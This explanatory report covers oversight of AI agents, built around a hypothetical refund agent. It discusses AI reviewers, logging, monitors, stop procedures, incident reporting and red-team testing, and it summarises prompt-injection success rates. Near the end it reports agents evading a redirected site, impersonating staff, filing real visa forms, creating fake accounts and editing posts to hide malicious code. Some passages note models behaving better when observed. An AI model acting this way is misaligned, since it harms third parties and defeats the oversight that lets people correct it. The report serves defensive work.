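Working without the agent keeps reviewers competent. IMDA warns about the loss of "tradecraft" when employees rely on agents. A clerk who has only ever approved an agent's proposals may not know what a suspicious complaint looks like. The retailer can also hide the agent's recommendation in some cases until the reviewer has made a decision, then compare the two.

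### Should AI reviewers take over?

An AI reviewer is a second model that evaluates the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" is one example, and it has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026. Addy Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex.

In auto mode, reading files and editing those in the current project need no review. Most other actions go through a fast filter, which blocks anything that looks doubtful. A slower check then uses reasoning to review the blocked actions and releases most of the harmless ones. If it confirms a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person.

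The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including them made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Human reviewers might benefit from the same restriction.

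The main argument for AI reviewers is that they are consistent. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the AI's catch rate stayed level however long the session lasted. The AI blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused six that it allowed. These figures imply that a system that stopped a command when either the person or the AI objected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the AI alone.

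Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the sessions.

AI reviewers make mistakes too. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few examples the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not authorised it to overwrite the work's history.

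This weakness would matter more for the refund agent. Claude Code's reviewer trusts the user's messages because they normally come from the person whose work is at risk, but the refund agent's messages come from customers, who could falsely claim that a supervisor approved the refund. Its AI reviewer should check the proposed refund against the retailer's rules and order records, and treat claims in the customer's email as unverified.

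Attackers can also practise against an AI reviewer. Apollo Research, a safety company, spent two weeks building attacks on auto mode, and the system still missed 7% of these attacks after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the AI reviewer, so most of the protection came from the models.

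Suppose the retailer has an AI reviewer screen the refunds first, and staff examine only those it flags. If it catches 89% of the four harmful refunds and wrongly flags 5% of the other 396, staff receive about 23 cases a day, of which three or four are harmful. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about two hours. Staff who find a real problem in every sixth or seventh case have more reason to pay attention than staff who find one in every hundredth.

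The other 377 refunds go out without human review, and about every other day one of them is harmful. A random check of 20 a day would include a harmful one only about once every six weeks. The retailer therefore has to plant test cases for the AI reviewer as well, and record the reviewer's version as it does the agent's. If the agent and the reviewer run on models from one provider, a single update could weaken both.

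Official rules partly allow this division of work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate but require a person's approval when they are high. Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons", so an AI reviewer can help the overseers of a high-risk system but can't replace them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Similarly, Kai, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all of his own coding but switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews other people's work for him.

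For the refund agent, it seems reasonable to let an AI reviewer clear refunds of up to perhaps $200 once it catches more planted cases than the staff do. People should still review larger refunds and changes to the agent's own limits, because each error costs more and there are few enough cases to examine properly.

### Who answers for a mistake

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility clearly for errors and harm that an agent causes. If a named person is responsible, customers and investigators know whom to ask, and at least one employee has a strong reason to act on a warning. Otherwise, the model supplier, the software team and customer service can each assume that another is dealing with the problem.

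Green warned that naming the wrong person as responsible does damage. If a retailer gives a clerk 30 seconds to review each refund and the clerk approves two harmful ones a day, those approvals result from the process the retailer designed. Disciplining the clerk would not change the process, and the next clerk would approve about as many harmful refunds.

Responsibility should therefore go to whoever can change the outcome. The reviewer answers for following the procedure and reporting anything odd. The customer service manager answers for the catch rate and the workload, and needs the authority to slow the agent down when there are too few reviewers. The executive who allowed the agent to issue refunds answers for the remaining expected losses.

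An AI reviewer doesn't change this, because customers and courts can't hold it accountable. The person who decided to rely on it becomes responsible for what it misses. If the manager asks for two more reviewers and the finance director refuses, the retailer should record the finance director's name next to the number of harmful refunds it now expects to pay.

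## Monitoring agents, stopping them and recovering

A manager who answers for the refund agent's mistakes has to notice them, stop them and repair the damage. That work depends on records and switches the retailer set up beforehand.

### What a log has to record

Suppose a bank queries a $120 refund that the agent issued three weeks ago. The payment service's record gives the amount, the card and the time, but not the reason. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, lists three questions that ordinary logs often can't be used to answer: what the model saw, why it chose a particular tool and whose authority it acted under. A log with enough detail to answer them for this refund would contain the following.

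| Field | Entry for this refund | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's email, its case number and its time of arrival | To find what started the run |
| Identities | The agent's own identifier, and the customer whose orders it could open | To establish whose authority the agent used |
| Version | The number of the approved configuration, including the dated model | To check whether an update caused the error |
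| Material read | The full text the model received, with order records and notes from memory | To find planted instructions or a misleading note |
| Tool call | The exact request, $120 to the original card | To separate the model's proposal from what the software did |
| Decision and approval | The policy rule that applied, the employee who approved, and the contents of their screen | To find out whether the approver had the facts |
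| Result | The payment service's confirmation number and the reply to the customer | To match the entry to money that moved |

Why the agent acted is the hardest part to establish. The scaffold can store the model's written explanation, but that text may not describe what caused the request. A better method is to send the saved material to the same model version 50 times, then remove one suspicious line and send it another 50 times. If the model proposes the refund in 45 of the runs with the line and three of the runs without it, the line very probably caused the refund. This works only if the retailer kept the exact text and the provider still offers that model version.

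The scaffold is the natural place to collect all this because, as Darinor points out, it handles everything the model receives and every tool call before it runs. But the order system, the mail service and the payment company keep their own logs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, lists fragmented logging among the main operational barriers. It cites research showing that communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of many agents at the same instant. Each log entry should therefore include the case number and the number of the entry that led to it, so that an investigator doesn't have to rely on the systems' clocks agreeing.

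In August 2026, CISA advised federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they could use the logs during an attack (Zorz, 2026, *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*). The retailer can test its own logging by picking ten old refunds at random and asking an employee who didn't build the system to reconstruct each one from the logs within an hour.

Storage is not a good reason to keep less. If each case produced 200 kilobytes of text, 2,000 cases a day would come to about 146 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap disk. Photographs, such as those of broken kettles, would take up more space than the text.

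### Protecting the log and the people in it

A faulty agent, or an attacker who controls one, may try to change the record. The scaffold should send its entries to storage where it can add but never edit or delete. Each entry can also include a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character changes. If somebody alters the record of a refund from March, the fingerprints from that entry onward no longer match. Someone who controlled the log's storage could recalculate them all, so the retailer should copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system every hour.

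This method can't detect entries that the scaffold never wrote, so the retailer also compares its log with the payment service's records every day. A payment without a matching entry means that either logging failed or the agent got around the policy software.

The retailer also needs its own copy of what the model received. Darinor gives OpenAI's default retention period for API data as 30 days, and some customers have terms under which OpenAI keeps nothing. Investigations often start later than that. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic detected it only in late September. By then, a 30-day record would no longer have covered July.

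Long, detailed records conflict with privacy. Customers' emails contain names, addresses and sometimes details of injuries, such as a burn from a kettle. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may hold personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Removing names may not be enough, because the times and details in an incident report could still help an outsider identify a user.

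As a compromise, the retailer could keep two records. It could store the full text for 90 days and require staff to give a case number and a reason before they open it. It could also keep a shorter record of each decision, without the email, for two years. When an incident comes to light, a manager would suspend deletion for the affected cases. These periods are invented, and the law may require different ones. Once the full text is deleted, nobody can repeat the experiment with the suspicious line. Keeping a random sample of cases, with the personal details replaced, would still make the experiment possible for some of them.

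### What monitors catch and miss

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three NIST workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts. They sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works, whether the service is consistent, how people interact with the system, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. The refund agent's drift measures belong to the first category and its reviewers' catch rate to the third.

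The report documents difficulties but doesn't recommend methods. Participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", which suggests that some companies have bought monitoring tools without deciding who responds to the alerts.

The retailer could use three kinds of monitor. Suppose a fraudster opens 60 accounts and, between 1 and 4 a.m., uses each one to claim $49 for a broken lamp.

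A rule-based alert compares activity with a fixed limit. The claims arrive at 20 an hour, far below the existing limit of 100, so they don't trigger the alert. Rules are easy to run and audit, but they catch only the problems somebody foresaw, and a fraudster who discovers a limit can stay under it.

Behavioural anomaly detection compares an agent's activity with its usual pattern. If the agent refunds 60 week-old accounts in one night instead of the usual two, the method would flag it, even though nobody wrote a rule about new accounts. It would also flag a surge of refunds after a kettle recall, which is unusual but harmless. It would miss a single wrong refund of $38, because thousands of correct refunds look like it. A new agent has no usual pattern, and Rao and colleagues list baselines and alarm thresholds among the gaps in current practice. They also cite research on the related problem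 that correct answers for live cases often arrive late, cost too much or never become available.

An AI monitor is a second model that reads the record of what the agent did. Unlike the AI reviewer that clears refunds in advance, it can examine many cases together afterward. Each of the 60 emails would look believable on its own, but a monitor reading the whole night's emails might detect the repeated wording. It might also detect that the agent had accepted a customer's claim about a supervisor's approval. However, planted text that misled the agent can mislead the monitor too, the monitor's answers vary from run to run, and every case it reads costs money.

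Some models may also behave better when observed. Rao and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as the one barrier specific to security monitoring, and cite cases where models detected that they were being evaluated. This risk matters more for a highly capable agent that works for days than for one with a handful of tools and a $50 spending limit. For both, records that the agent didn't write, such as the payment company's, are better evidence than its own account.

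### Why monitors need tests of their own

The three monitors all read the same log, so none of them can detect a payment that the scaffold fails to record. If each monitor missed 30% of harmful events, all three together could therefore miss far more than the 2.7% expected if their misses were independent.

A broken monitor raises no alarms, so its failure can be mistaken for a day without incidents. The retailer can send a harmless test event through the system every hour and have separate software warn the manager if the expected alert doesn't arrive. It should also plant realistic frauds, as it does for its reviewers, because the hourly event only shows that alerts get through, not that the monitor can detect fraud.

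Companies with far more expertise than a retailer have had trouble monitoring agents. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Verma (2026) argues more generally in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do.

Oversight sometimes lapses because the person responsible is away. The evaluation company Trajectory Labs published an account of a test in which its agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. In it, the company mentioned a lapse in oversight when a manager went on medical leave, according to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. An alert that goes to one named manager should therefore pass automatically to a named deputy if the manager doesn't respond.

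### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA set out their ten practices in five stages, from preparing for an incident to reporting one.

| Stage | Practices | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limits in the policy software, a tested stop and a duty roster |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Alerts on refunds, with hourly test events |
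| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity | A frozen copy of the log and memory, and suspended payments |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | A repair, a new test and a restart on lower limits |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Sharing information publicly | Messages to customers and the payment company |

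Under the first practice, the agencies recommend many of the limits that suit any agent, such as minimal access and a strict list of permitted network connections. They also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, with an agent's working environment discarded after each task so that nothing hidden in it survives. A written control policy should match defined scenarios to responses, with software to enforce them. Organisations should also build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly. The agencies tell designers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They advise testing controls with AI as well as with people, but using AI testers only where straying outside the test couldn't harm critical systems.

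The second practice covers people and includes criteria and severity scores for incidents, drills, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent auditors. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work, so for now each organisation needs its own scale. Drills can be simple. For example, In-Q-Tel (2026), an investor that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails.

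For the later stages, Hoefer describes keeping tamper-resistant logs, reconstructing what the agents did, analyzing root causes, writing an after-action report and strengthening controls before a system resumes.

Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and that the department processed none of them. No attacker was involved. A network allowlist that excluded the State Department's site would have prevented all 20 submissions, and an alert on connections to government sites could have revealed the first in May.

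The agencies have been inconsistent about who should use the practices. The document mainly addresses developers and evaluators, and Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that it especially concerns models before release and those with reduced safeguards. Yet NSA (2026) strongly encouraged "all organizations" that use such systems to adopt it. The retailer rents its model and never holds the weights, so it can safely ignore the advice on channels for copying them, but the advice on rapid stops still applies.

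### How quickly a stop has to work

NIST (2026) lists the right frequency of monitoring among its open questions. For an agent that pays out money, the retailer can work it out from the loss it could tolerate:

loss ≤ rate × cap × delay

The rate is the highest number of automatic refunds an hour, the cap is the most the agent can pay in one refund, and the delay is the time from the first bad refund until payments stop. At 200 refunds an hour of $50 each, a 15-minute delay costs up to $2,500. If nobody responds overnight for eight hours, the fault costs up to $80,000. A second cap of $3,000 an hour would limit the overnight loss to $24,000 but wouldn't reduce the 15-minute loss, which is already below that cap.

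The formula holds only if the agent issues refunds at an even pace. A limit of 200 refunds in any 60 minutes would allow a faulty agent to issue all 200 in the first minute and lose $10,000 before any alert reached a manager. The policy software can prevent this by spacing automatic refunds at least 18 seconds apart. The agent normally issues about one every two minutes, and few honest customers would notice the wait.

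Turned around, the formula gives the time available:

delay ≤ tolerable loss / (rate × cap)

If the retailer can tolerate a loss of $1,000, payments have to stop within six minutes. That time has to cover noticing the fault, alerting somebody, making a decision and carrying it out.

The existing alert, which triggers at more than 100 refunds in 60 minutes, is much too slow. If a fault began after a quiet hour and the agent issued a refund every 18 seconds, the alert would trigger after about 30 minutes, when the agent had already paid out about $5,000. If the alert then took five minutes to arrive and the manager took ten to act, the loss would be about $7,500, seven times the tolerable loss, even if the manager made no mistakes.

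The retailer could instead have the software suspend payments automatically whenever the agent issues 20 automatic refunds in ten minutes, compared with the usual five or six. At full pace, the agent would reach the 20th refund in just under six minutes, having paid out $1,000. A product recall would sometimes trigger a false stop, which a manager could lift under their own name. Alternatively, the retailer could lower the maximum refund rate. At 40 refunds an hour, the agent would take half an hour to lose $1,000, so a person would have time to respond, but some honest customers would have to wait at busy times.

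A slow fault can cost more than a fast one. An agent that wrongly paid five extra refunds an hour would set off neither of these alarms. At $50 per refund, the losses would reach the $80,000 mark in 320 hours, a little over 13 days. Sampled checks and drift monitoring have to catch that kind of fault, so the formula should include their delay too.

The formula covers only money. If the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, a refund cap does not limit the harm, which is a good reason to require approval for such actions or forbid them.

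### Stopping the agent, step by step

The retailer should write the procedure down in advance and let the duty manager start it with one command. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to begin by listing every identity, key and token an AI system uses. Without this list, the manager can't know whether the first step is complete.

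1. **Revoke credentials.** The manager disables the agent's identity, so it can't obtain new tokens, and suspends the credential that the policy software uses to pay automatic refunds. Disabling the identity alone isn't enough. Some services accept a token until it expires, and ten more minutes at full pace would cost about $1,700. Staff who issue refunds by hand need a separate credential, or the stop will block them too.
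2. **Block tools.** The policy software refuses every call and cancels approved refunds that are still waiting for payment. The manager then attempts a $1 refund through the agent's route, which must fail.
3. **Halt sub-agents and scheduled work.** The refund agent may have passed tasks to other agents, with tokens of their own, or set a job to run at midnight. All copies of the agent have to stop as well.
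4. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the agent's memory, its working text and its queue of tasks before anyone shuts down its environment. They also suspend the deletion of logs and ask the model provider to keep its records.
5. **Undo what can be undone.** Staff recall replacements that haven't left the warehouse, reverse store credit and correct false messages. Most refunds won't come back. People should do this work, because the agent may repeat the fault while repairing it.
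6. **Verify before restarting.** A named person confirms that the cause is known or contained and that the agent passes its tests.

A manager who only ended the agent's process would skip most of these steps. Many servers automatically restart a program that stops, and the new copy would load the same memory and carry on. Refunds already in the payment company's queue would still go out. A sub-agent would keep working on its task, and anyone who had stolen a token could keep using it. Ending the process first can also erase the working text, which may be the only copy of the instruction that caused the fault.

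A block can also fail. In the Trajectory Labs test, the company had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's website for answers that didn't exist and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but according to Neely, they twice recognised the copy and found their way back to the real site. The retailer's agent has far fewer tools and a much duller task, but in the second step somebody should still check from the agent's side that the route is closed.

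### When an abrupt halt does harm

If a stop arrives after the payment service sends a $45 refund but before the scaffold records it, the agent will find the complaint unresolved when it restarts and pay again. To prevent this, the scaffold gives each refund a unique reference, and the payment service rejects a second payment with the same reference.

Other agents can leave worse damage behind if they are stopped partway through a task. One that installs security updates might leave a server half-updated and unable to start. An agent moving stock between two warehouses might have removed items from one record without adding them to the other. For such work, the designer has to define safe stopping points and let the agent finish or reverse its current step before it stops. If an attacker may be in control, the manager should usually cut access at once and accept this damage, because the attacker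 could use any delay to do more harm.

Stopping an agent completely also leaves customers waiting. The refund agent completes 1,300 cases a day without human involvement. If each took an employee six minutes, staff would need 130 hours a day to do the same work. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the agent, which lengthens the delay in the loss formula.

Saul proposes preparing a decision tree that shows what the company can isolate without breaking its live service and what harm doing nothing would cause. The tree for the refund agent could have three branches.

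| Signal | Response | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Too many errors in sampled refunds | Small refunds need approval | Everything else |
| Refunds far above the usual pace | The software suspends all automatic payments | Order lookups and replies to customers |
| A payment with no log entry, or signs that someone else controls the agent | The manager isolates the agent completely | Only the work that staff can do by hand |

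The smaller responses make an early stop more likely, because the manager doesn't have to choose between closing customer service and waiting for more evidence. The retailer should practise the complete stop at least once or twice a year, both at night and during the day, and record how long it takes. It can't rely on a staff estimate of that time to claim that losses will stay below $1,000.

### Bringing the agent back

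Before restarting the agent, staff have to find every affected case, because the first bad refund reported is rarely the first one the agent issued. If a planted instruction caused the problem, they search the stored emails for similar text. If a note in memory caused it, they look for every case that used the note. If a faulty update caused it, they retrieve every case with that version number. These searches are short if the log contains the fields in the first table.

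The retailer then restores the agent's memory from the last copy made before the first affected case, issues new credentials and repairs whatever failed. Going back to an older version of the agent may not be safe, since it may contain a flaw that the newer one corrected. The agent is then tested again on its 500 cases and on new ones based on the incident.

The seventh practice is to strengthen containment as well as verify it. If text hidden in a customer's email led the agent to pay a refund, similar text may work again after the retailer removes that email. The retailer needs at least one new control, such as a rule that compares the refund with the price in the order record.

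The agent can return in stages. If it is limited to 20 evenly spaced automatic refunds an hour in the first week, a 15-minute delay would cost at most $250. The usual rate is about 33 an hour, so staff would have to approve some refunds until the limit went back up.

### Who hears about it

Parnes criticises the October practices for leaving victims exposed. Only two of them offer outsiders anything. The second provides a reporting channel, and the eighth, which is voluntary, covers coordination with affected parties. But the company at fault runs the reporting channel, and a victim who gets no answer can't use the practices to demand one.

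The false tip in Philadelphia only partly supports the criticism. The police complained that it took roughly two months to detect and report the tip. Anthropic detected it in late September and told them in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about it. A strict notification deadline would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most, while better monitoring could have prevented the rest.

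An outsider may not know that an agent was involved. When Andrew's agent cancelled another gym member's place on the waiting list, that member would have seen only a missing booking. A reporting channel helps an outsider only if the agent identified itself and its operator, which ordinary consumer agents often don't do.

Epoch AI, itself an affected party, has proposed three minimum standards for companies that test agents: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test, and full reporting afterwards. Consent would give outsiders a say before any harm occurs, whereas the October practices leave coordination with them to the last stage. Requiring consent suits planned tests, where the tester knows which websites the agents will visit, but would be much less practical for a retailer whose agent deals with strangers all day.

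Mandatory reporting has gaps too. In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes what followed. California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that even where reporting laws existed, the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies responsible and the companies they had breached.

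In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. This would still leave out most companies that only use agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that covers more than the leading laboratories. It notes that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents by early 2026. It also cites researchers in Toronto who had shown that freely available models could power a self-spreading computer worm. A reporting law limited to the largest developers would miss much of this activity.

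Companies have a reason to keep incident reports vague. Hoefer warns that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes two activities that could ease this conflict between candor and legal risk. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, government and civil society for learning and prevention.

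The retailer could make the same separation. Within, say, three days of confirming an incident, it would tell customers and the payment company what the agent did, which of their payments or data it touched, and whom to contact. The analysis of causes would follow when it was ready, and the retailer could also share it, with customers' details removed, with other companies that use the same agent. It should share near-misses with them too. If the policy software refuses 40 attempts to send refunds to a stranger's card, no customer has lost anything and the retailer doesn't have to notify anyone, but another company with the same agent and no such rule would want to know about the attempts.

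## Testing an agent and proving that it meets a standard

A company that wants others to trust its agent has to show that its safeguards work, not just list them. Suppose a payment company will handle a retailer's automatic refunds only if the retailer can prove that its agent stays within its limits. The retailer then needs to test the whole agent, run enough trials to estimate how reliably it does so, and have someone other than its own developers check the results.

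### Testing the whole agent

A model's score on a publicly available safety test is weak evidence about the safety of an agent that uses it, because the same model could operate under a $50 limit at one retailer and no limit at another. Baek and colleagues make the point more generally that security depends on the complete system.

Some faults appear only when two parts of a system work together. Suppose the policy software treats the amount in a refund request as cents, and the payment service treats it as dollars. The policy software would approve a request for 4,000 as a $40 refund, and the payment service would pay the customer $4,000, even though the model, the policy software and the payment service could each pass a separate test.

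The tester therefore runs the approved configuration on a test copy, connected to a fake payment service that records refunds without paying them, and counts both the improper requests the model makes and the payments that would have gone out. If 1,000 emails with planted instructions lead to 40 improper requests and the policy software refuses 38 of them, the model fails in 4% of cases and the whole system in 0.2%. A retailer that published only the 0.2% would hide how much the system depends on the policy software.

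Baek and colleagues examined 11 security benchmarks and 22 studies that attacked agents and released their materials. Most of this work concerns attacks on single agents through prompts, memory and tools. Long tasks, teams of agents and attacks that work through the human supervisor get less attention. The retailer can borrow many injection tests from this research, but it will probably have to write its own tests of long tasks and approvals.

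### A test for each way of failing

The figures and intervals below suit the refund agent. Certain changes also call for a new test straight away.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing past limits | Sends emails with hidden instructions, invented approvals and claims split into small amounts | Money or data goes to the wrong person | Before release, then every three months with new attacks |
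| Long tasks | Runs 2,000 cases in a row with memory switched on, including customers who argue for 30 messages | The agent decides the same case differently late in the run | Before release, then every six months |
| Ambiguous instructions | Sends requests such as "refund the kettle" from a customer who bought two | The agent guesses and pays instead of asking | Before release, then monthly |
| Failing tools | Makes the order system time out, return old data or report an error after a payment has gone through | The agent pays twice, invents a record or looks for another route | Before release, then every six months |
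| Approval and stopping drills | Plants harmful refunds in the reviewers' queue and stops the agent in the middle of a payment | Reviewers miss too many, or payments continue for too long | Before release, then quarterly for approvals and twice a year for stops |

The long-task test needs repeated cases. The tester can put the same 50 cases at the start and end of the run, with different names and order numbers. If the agent refunds 30 of them at the start and 41 at the end, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

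A time-out is the most useful tool failure to simulate, because the agent can't tell whether the customer has already received the money. A good agent checks the payment record or passes the case to staff. The tester should also cut off the agent's access to the payment record, since the payment and record services may well fail together.

The tester needs a way to notice which types of attack the tests have missed. NIST's draft taxonomy includes an index of attacks on agents that is detailed enough to cite individual entries. For each entry, an auditor could ask the retailer to show a test or explain why the attack doesn't apply.

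### How many trials are enough

Because an agent's answers vary, one pass proves little. If the agent fails in a share p of cases, and each trial is independent of the others, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually set the formula equal to 0.05 to find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. For small failure rates, this gives n ≈ 3/p, where n is the number of clean cases and p is the failure rate. For a 1% failure rate, at 95% confidence, that is 300 clean cases, the number the retailer needed before raising its $50 limit.

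| Failure rate the test can rule out | Clean trials needed | Bad refunds the limit still allows, of 800 a day | Cost at five cents a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 8 a day | $15 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 0.8 a day | $150 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | About one every 12 days | $1,500 |

An agent that handles 800 refunds a day could issue eight bad ones a day, or nearly 3,000 a year, and still meet a 1% limit. Its true error rate may be far lower, but 300 trials can't establish that.

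Computing time is cheap, but somebody has to determine the right answer to every test case. If an experienced employee needs three minutes to decide one, 3,000 different cases take 150 hours. The retailer could instead run ten cases 300 times each, which would take only 30 minutes of the employee's time but would measure only how consistently the agent handles those ten. If the agent mishandled 5% of all types of complaint, there would be about a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen types included none of the mishandled ones.

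The rule "no failures in 300 trials" is also rather harsh. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would have a 26% chance of failing at least one trial and therefore the test. A fairer rule allows one failure in about 475 trials, which supports the same limit. The same agent would fail that test only about 8% of the time.

The retailer has to choose the rule before testing starts. If an agent really fails in 1% of cases, a developer who ran the test ten times and reported the best result would have roughly a 40% chance of passing. An auditor should therefore ask for the record of every run, including abandoned ones.

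### Why attackers break the arithmetic

These calculations are valid only if the test cases resemble the cases the agent will meet. That is a fair assumption for honest customers, but an attacker looks for the unusual email that works. If a planted instruction succeeds once in 100 attempts, someone who sends 300 emails has a 95% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the wording that worked. Passing even 3,000 trials on ordinary complaints would not show how the agent handles that email.

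In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, first published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Hijacking" is CAISI's word for indirect prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters planted instructions while doing an ordinary task.

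The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, to develop attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another, to avoid fitting them to the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they were not designed for.

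The model is now two years old, so the 81% doesn't apply to current agents. The gap between the two figures is still instructive because both tests used the same model. A retailer that tested it only with the known attacks would have underestimated the danger by a factor of seven.

CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than the average suggests. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A standard should require separate results for each type of harm, because a reader who sees only the average could overlook a smaller number of thefts among the harmless emails.

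Newer models still have this problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. The full analysis, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as both governments' institutes.

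An average of about 19,000 attempts per model is far more than most fraudsters would make, so one success isn't strong evidence against a model. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. CAISI reports that success rates differed sharply and did not consistently follow capability, so the retailer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Attacks that beat the more robust models were also likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A tester with little time should therefore start with attacks that have already beaten a robust model.

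The contest also considered whether an attack stayed hidden from the user. Dziemian and colleagues explain that users who don't notice the manipulation are likely to accept a harmful result as legitimate. For the refund agent, the tester should read its reply and its summary for staff, as well as the payment record.

A single success rate can be misleading, as an earlier contest shows. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents using 22 different models, and more than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The benchmark figure is closer to what an agent faces from an attacker who already knows what works, because the contest figure includes many failed ideas.

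Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests, whose attacks never adapt, create a false sense of security. Zou works for Gray Swan, which benefits when companies pay for live attackers instead, but CAISI's results support the argument.

Testers can't calculate a failure rate for attackers who haven't tried yet, no matter how many trials they run. They can instead report their effort, for example that two specialists who knew the agent's instructions spent 40 hours trying and never got it to send money to the wrong account. Another tester can repeat that work. The retailer still depends on its caps against any attack that nobody found.

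### The UK test that reached real people

A test that AISI ran in July 2026 showed why the test environment needs limits of its own. The task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which an agent breaks into a simulated network to retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

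In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

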